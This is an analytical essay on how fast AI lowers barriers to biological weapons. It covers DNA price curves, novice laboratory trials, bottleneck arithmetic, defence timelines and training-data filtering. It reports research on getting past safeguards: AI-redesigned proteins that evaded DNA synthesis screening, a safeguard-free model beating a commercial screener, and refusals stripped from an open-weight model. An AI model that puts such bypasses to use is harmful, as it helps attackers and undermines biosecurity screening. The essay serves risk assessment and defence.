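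Withholding a biology program's code may protect less than it used to if a published paper describes the program. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biology programs from their papers, its versions achieved 82% of the originals' performance on average. Private data is harder to replace. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* calls data a critical bottleneck and predicts that it will widen the gap between open and proprietary biology models.

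These programs are free, so there is no price trend to extrapolate, but general models are changing who can use them. GPT-5.6 Sol could operate several of them in sequence, which used to take training in computational biology. The number of capable users therefore depends, as access to advice does, on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. Good judgment about what to design is scarcer than the ability to run the software. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas and often overstated what a design could achieve, and Anthropic concluded that the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

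### Two price curves for DNA

The price of materials has been tracked the longest. In the early 2000s Rob Carlson began plotting the cost of reading DNA (sequencing) and writing it (synthesis) in what are now known as Carlson curves. The curves are a useful test of extrapolation because the two costs followed similar trends at first and then diverged sharply.

According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a fall of about 35% a year. Extending that trend gives a forecast of about $1.2 million for January 2012, roughly 150 times the actual cost of under $8,000. By then, new kinds of sequencing machine had replaced the old ones.

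A forecaster using the random-walk formula from earlier would not have been prepared for this. Using the volatility that Farmer and Lafond's line gives for a technology improving at this rate, the miss was more than five times the standard error. It was still almost four times the standard error after widening it to allow for shocks that persist.

A forecaster who then trusted the new trend would have been wrong in the other direction. Between October 2007 and January 2012, the cost fell fivefold a year:

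| Forecast made in | Trend extended | Forecast for | Forecast | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 35% fall a year | January 2012 | $1.2 million | Under $8,000 |
| January 2012 | Fivefold fall a year | October 2015 | $18 | About $1,200 |

The cost of sequencing fell about fivefold a year for about four years, then the decline slowed sharply, to about 23% a year from 2012 to 2022. Fivefold a year is at the slow end of the range for declines in AI prices, and the detailed record of those prices also covers roughly four years.

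The price of DNA synthesis never fell as suddenly as the price of sequencing. A custom gene cost more than $10 per letter of DNA around 2000 and roughly 10 cents in the mid-2010s, a fall of about a quarter each year, and the price has moved little since. A forecast that synthesis prices would follow sequencing prices would have been badly wrong after 2007. The difference helps defenders, because cheap sequencing helps them find new diseases, while cheap synthesis makes materials easier for attackers to afford.

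Access to dangerous materials also depends more on whether sellers refuse orders than on price. A buyer whose order is refused can't get the material from that company at any price. The date when these materials become widely available therefore depends on how many sellers check their orders, which no experience curve can predict.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

Many scientists expect hands-on skill to be the hardest part for AI to replace. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus, with harmless substitutes. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the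 safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

Hong and colleagues got a more sensitive estimate by pooling all five tasks. In that estimate, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These results suggest that AI helped modestly, and they make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

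The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The results therefore can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory and finish the whole job. They don't apply to people with training.

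Experts and forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the lab. Experts had earlier underestimated how soon models would pass a virology test. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a group that included biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. Hong and colleagues report that the average forecasts from this survey were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

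AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written questions, and 47 people with a technical background for programming tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

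### Bad advice or clumsy hands

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial weakens the usual explanation for its result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at one task that began with a planning step on the computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having made the right choice. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 used a workable plan in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

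The success rate for the manual part was therefore up to 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. If the models had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a good plan despite poor advice may also have been better at the manual work. But wrong advice from mid-2025 models clearly contributed to the failures, and advice is the component that improves fastest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

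Laboratory trials are slow compared with the open-weight lag. The participants finished in late August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Before the trial ended, OpenAI had already released gpt-oss, which could roughly match o3 after retraining. Trial results can thus show a closed model's effect only after people can download a similar model. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months and names a shortage of skilled staff, rather than cost, as the main obstacle.

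Shorter trials can test newer models, but they measure less. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory project, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert gave zero to nine of the Beam users' plans and eight of the Kimi users' plans. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

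That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped. Ten plans, one of them good, are also too few to estimate how often good plans occur. Averages and medians are poor guides to the risk, because an attack needs only one unusually capable person. But nobody tested whether the best plan would have worked.

### Why a price forecast for the model gives the wrong date

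Suppose a project costs 100 units at the start: 40 for advice and design, 10 for materials, and 50 for skilled work and a place to do it. Each year, the price of advice and design falls by 80%, materials get 10% cheaper, and the other costs stay the same. After one year, advice and design cost 8 units, but the whole project still costs 67. These figures are invented, but they show how far a forecast can go wrong if it tracks only the price of the AI model's help.

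| After | Forecast from the price of AI alone | Cost of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 67 |
| 2 years | 4 | 60 |
| 3 years | 0.8 | 58 |

The model-only forecast has the project costing less than 1% of its original price after three years, but it still costs more than half. Cheaper advice can't bring the total below 50, however far its price falls. If the attacker needs all the components and each becomes available on its own date, the rule is simple:

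$$T = \max(T_{\text{advice}},\,T_{\text{software}},\,T_{\text{materials}},\,T_{\text{skill}}).$$

The cost of the slowest component can also fall suddenly. If a robot or a hired laboratory could do the skilled work for a tenth of the cost, the total after three years would drop from 58 to about 13. No one could have predicted this drop from the earlier prices, just as no one could have predicted the new sequencing machines from the prices before 2007.

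*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI connected to automated laboratories may let untrusted users get around the need for hands-on skill. OpenAI already tests how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out alone (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Simulated work leaves out spills, contamination and faulty equipment, and NTI still considered physical laboratory work a significant constraint in spring 2026. Commercial laboratories can also check their customers and refuse suspicious requests, so an attacker who hires one to make up for missing skill takes on a new risk of being caught.

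The rule of the slowest component works for things that a person either has or lacks. But often each step has some chance of success, and the chances multiply. If the advice is right a quarter of the time and the manual work succeeds 4% of the time, the project succeeds 1% of the time. Perfect advice would raise that to 4%, even if the person got no better at the manual work. Better advice therefore increases the danger before the manual work gets any easier, especially if many people try.

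The slowest component also depends on who is trying. A novice needs months of practice, while a trained biologist already has the manual skills and may lack only expertise in another speciality. Anthropic tested the second case in a defensive exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Five teams of biologists, two of which included plant disease specialists, had 16 hours with Mythos 5.1. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that AI can already replace some specialist knowledge for people with general training.

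Forecasters should therefore give separate dates for trained biologists and novices. Open-weight models trail closed models by a few months, which is a reasonable estimate of how long safeguards on closed models delay trained biologists' access to advice. For novices, the date depends on laboratory trials and automation. Existing data doesn't support fitting a curve to either, so it is more honest to give a range of several years than a precise date based on the price of AI.

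### The defenders' calendar

Comparing how long defenders and attackers need works for biology as well as software, but both sides are slower in biology. Attackers need longer to turn a downloaded model into a working attack, and most defences take years to build.

| Defence | Rough time to put in place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Update screening software | Weeks to months | Ordinary software update |
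| Pass a law that requires screening | 1 to 3 years | Estimate |
| Build a national early-detection network | 2 to 5 years | Estimate |
| Develop a vaccine once a new disease appears | 326 days, with a goal of 100 | Covid-19 and the 100 Days Mission |
| Stockpile reusable respirators | 1 to 3 years | Estimate |
| Clean the air in most public buildings | 10 years or more | Estimate |

In synthesis screening, a company checks whether an order contains a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The software that checks sequences can keep up with AI. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign proteins so that screening programs missed them. Before reporting this, they had worked with the companies on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. In June 2026, SecureBio found that a version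 of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could still usually get past one commercial program, but it used a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

The law has moved more slowly. A 2024 US framework required screening only for purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules, which can become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree. In September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still saw gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. A careful company can refuse an order today, but this achieves little if another seller doesn't check.

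Vaccine response time is measured from when somebody identifies the disease, so a delay in the spread of AI doesn't directly shorten it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine 326 days later. Half the world's people had received a first dose by about the end of October 2021. In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days. Meeting that goal would depend on factories, prototype vaccines and trial plans that governments pay for years in advance.

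Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If cases double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days. Finding the outbreak two weeks sooner cuts the number of cases on any given day to a quarter. If respirators and cleaner air slow the doubling to once every three weeks, cases grow only about 27-fold in 100 days. This arithmetic ignores immunity and changes in behaviour, but it explains why defenders want protection that works before anyone has a vaccine.

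Cheap sequencing allows earlier detection. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers and look for anything new that is spreading, without knowing in advance what it is. Respirators and air treatment also work without that knowledge, because a good filter stops particles whatever they carry. Air treatment takes longest because it has to reach millions of rooms. ASHRAE, the engineering society that sets American ventilation standards, wrote a standard for controlling airborne infection in about half a year in 2023. But a country that refitted its public buildings at a steady pace over ten years would complete only about 6% of them in seven months.

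Of these defences, only the software update can comfortably be finished within a lag of four to seven months. For the others, the time before novices can do the manual work matters far more than the time before they can download a model. Governments can use those extra years only if they start before the danger is certain. If they waited until a trial found a large effect, they would still have most of the work to do.

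A state with its own laboratories faces few of the barriers that stop a lone attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis of nine layers of defence. It suggests that restricting information and materials may block individuals, but that states mostly have to be deterred. Detection, vaccines and clean air help against attacks by either, and against natural epidemics.

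### Whether filtering training data buys time

Developers could lengthen the lag for biology alone by publishing models trained without its most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

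The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. That is a real improvement on refusals, which OpenAI could remove from gpt-oss without harming its other abilities. But the attack was small by the standards of OpenAI's study, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Training a model of this size on that much text would take less than a day on one modern data-centre chip. Collecting suitable text would probably be a bigger obstacle for an attacker.

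Filtered models could also still use the missing facts when the researchers supplied them, as a search tool would. This matters more now that models routinely search the web. The study tested filtering on substitute knowledge rather than truly dangerous knowledge, and it didn't establish how well the method works for much larger models.

Filtering out only some of a model's biology training data may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model was as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this cut. A capable model can apparently learn much the same material from half as many examples.

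The time gained by filtering depends mostly on other developers. If one company filters its model and a rival publishes an equally capable unfiltered one two months later, the filter has added two months of delay. Filtering adds no delay for capabilities that unfiltered models already have. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison beat the human reference score on a SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens. Filtering is therefore most valuable for the next large advance, and only if every developer near the open-weight frontier does it. A few extra months would be a noticeable share of the whole buffer for trained biologists, but would matter less for novices, who need more than advice.

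### The case that the risk is overstated

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. The laboratory trial supports them, since access to the best models of the day did not raise the number of novices who finished. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also supports them. In the early 1990s it had money, trained scientists and years to work, but as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. Test scores can also mislead. In Anthropic's exercises, Mythos 5.1 gave confident plans with large errors, and users without expertise tended to carry those errors forward.

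In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. In their view, a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an entirely new failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so those skills are not rare.

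The laboratory trial also supports part of this reply. Nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks within eight weeks without a teacher, and having AI made little difference. If about 6% of motivated beginners can do that, lack of experience is a weak barrier. But the organisers gave them a working laboratory and the right materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is also harder to interpret now, because its scientists could not use AI to check their work, and AI is most likely to catch errors of judgment by trained people.

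Attempted biological attacks are rare, or rarely noticed. Gounder discusses five cases, all involving scientists, of risky biology that Anthropic found on its service and published in September 2026. Research that looks alarming may have a legitimate purpose, so five cases are weak evidence about how many people intend harm. They do suggest that the people asking for help with risky biology include some with training, who may lack only advice.

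The sceptics are probably right that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Their argument is weaker for 2026 models, which make fewer planning errors, and for people who already have a biology degree. Anthropic can't rule out that its newest models significantly help people with basic scientific training to make known weapons, so it applies the safeguards it would use if they did. An open-weight developer could not add such safeguards to a model it had already released if a later trial showed that the sceptics were wrong.
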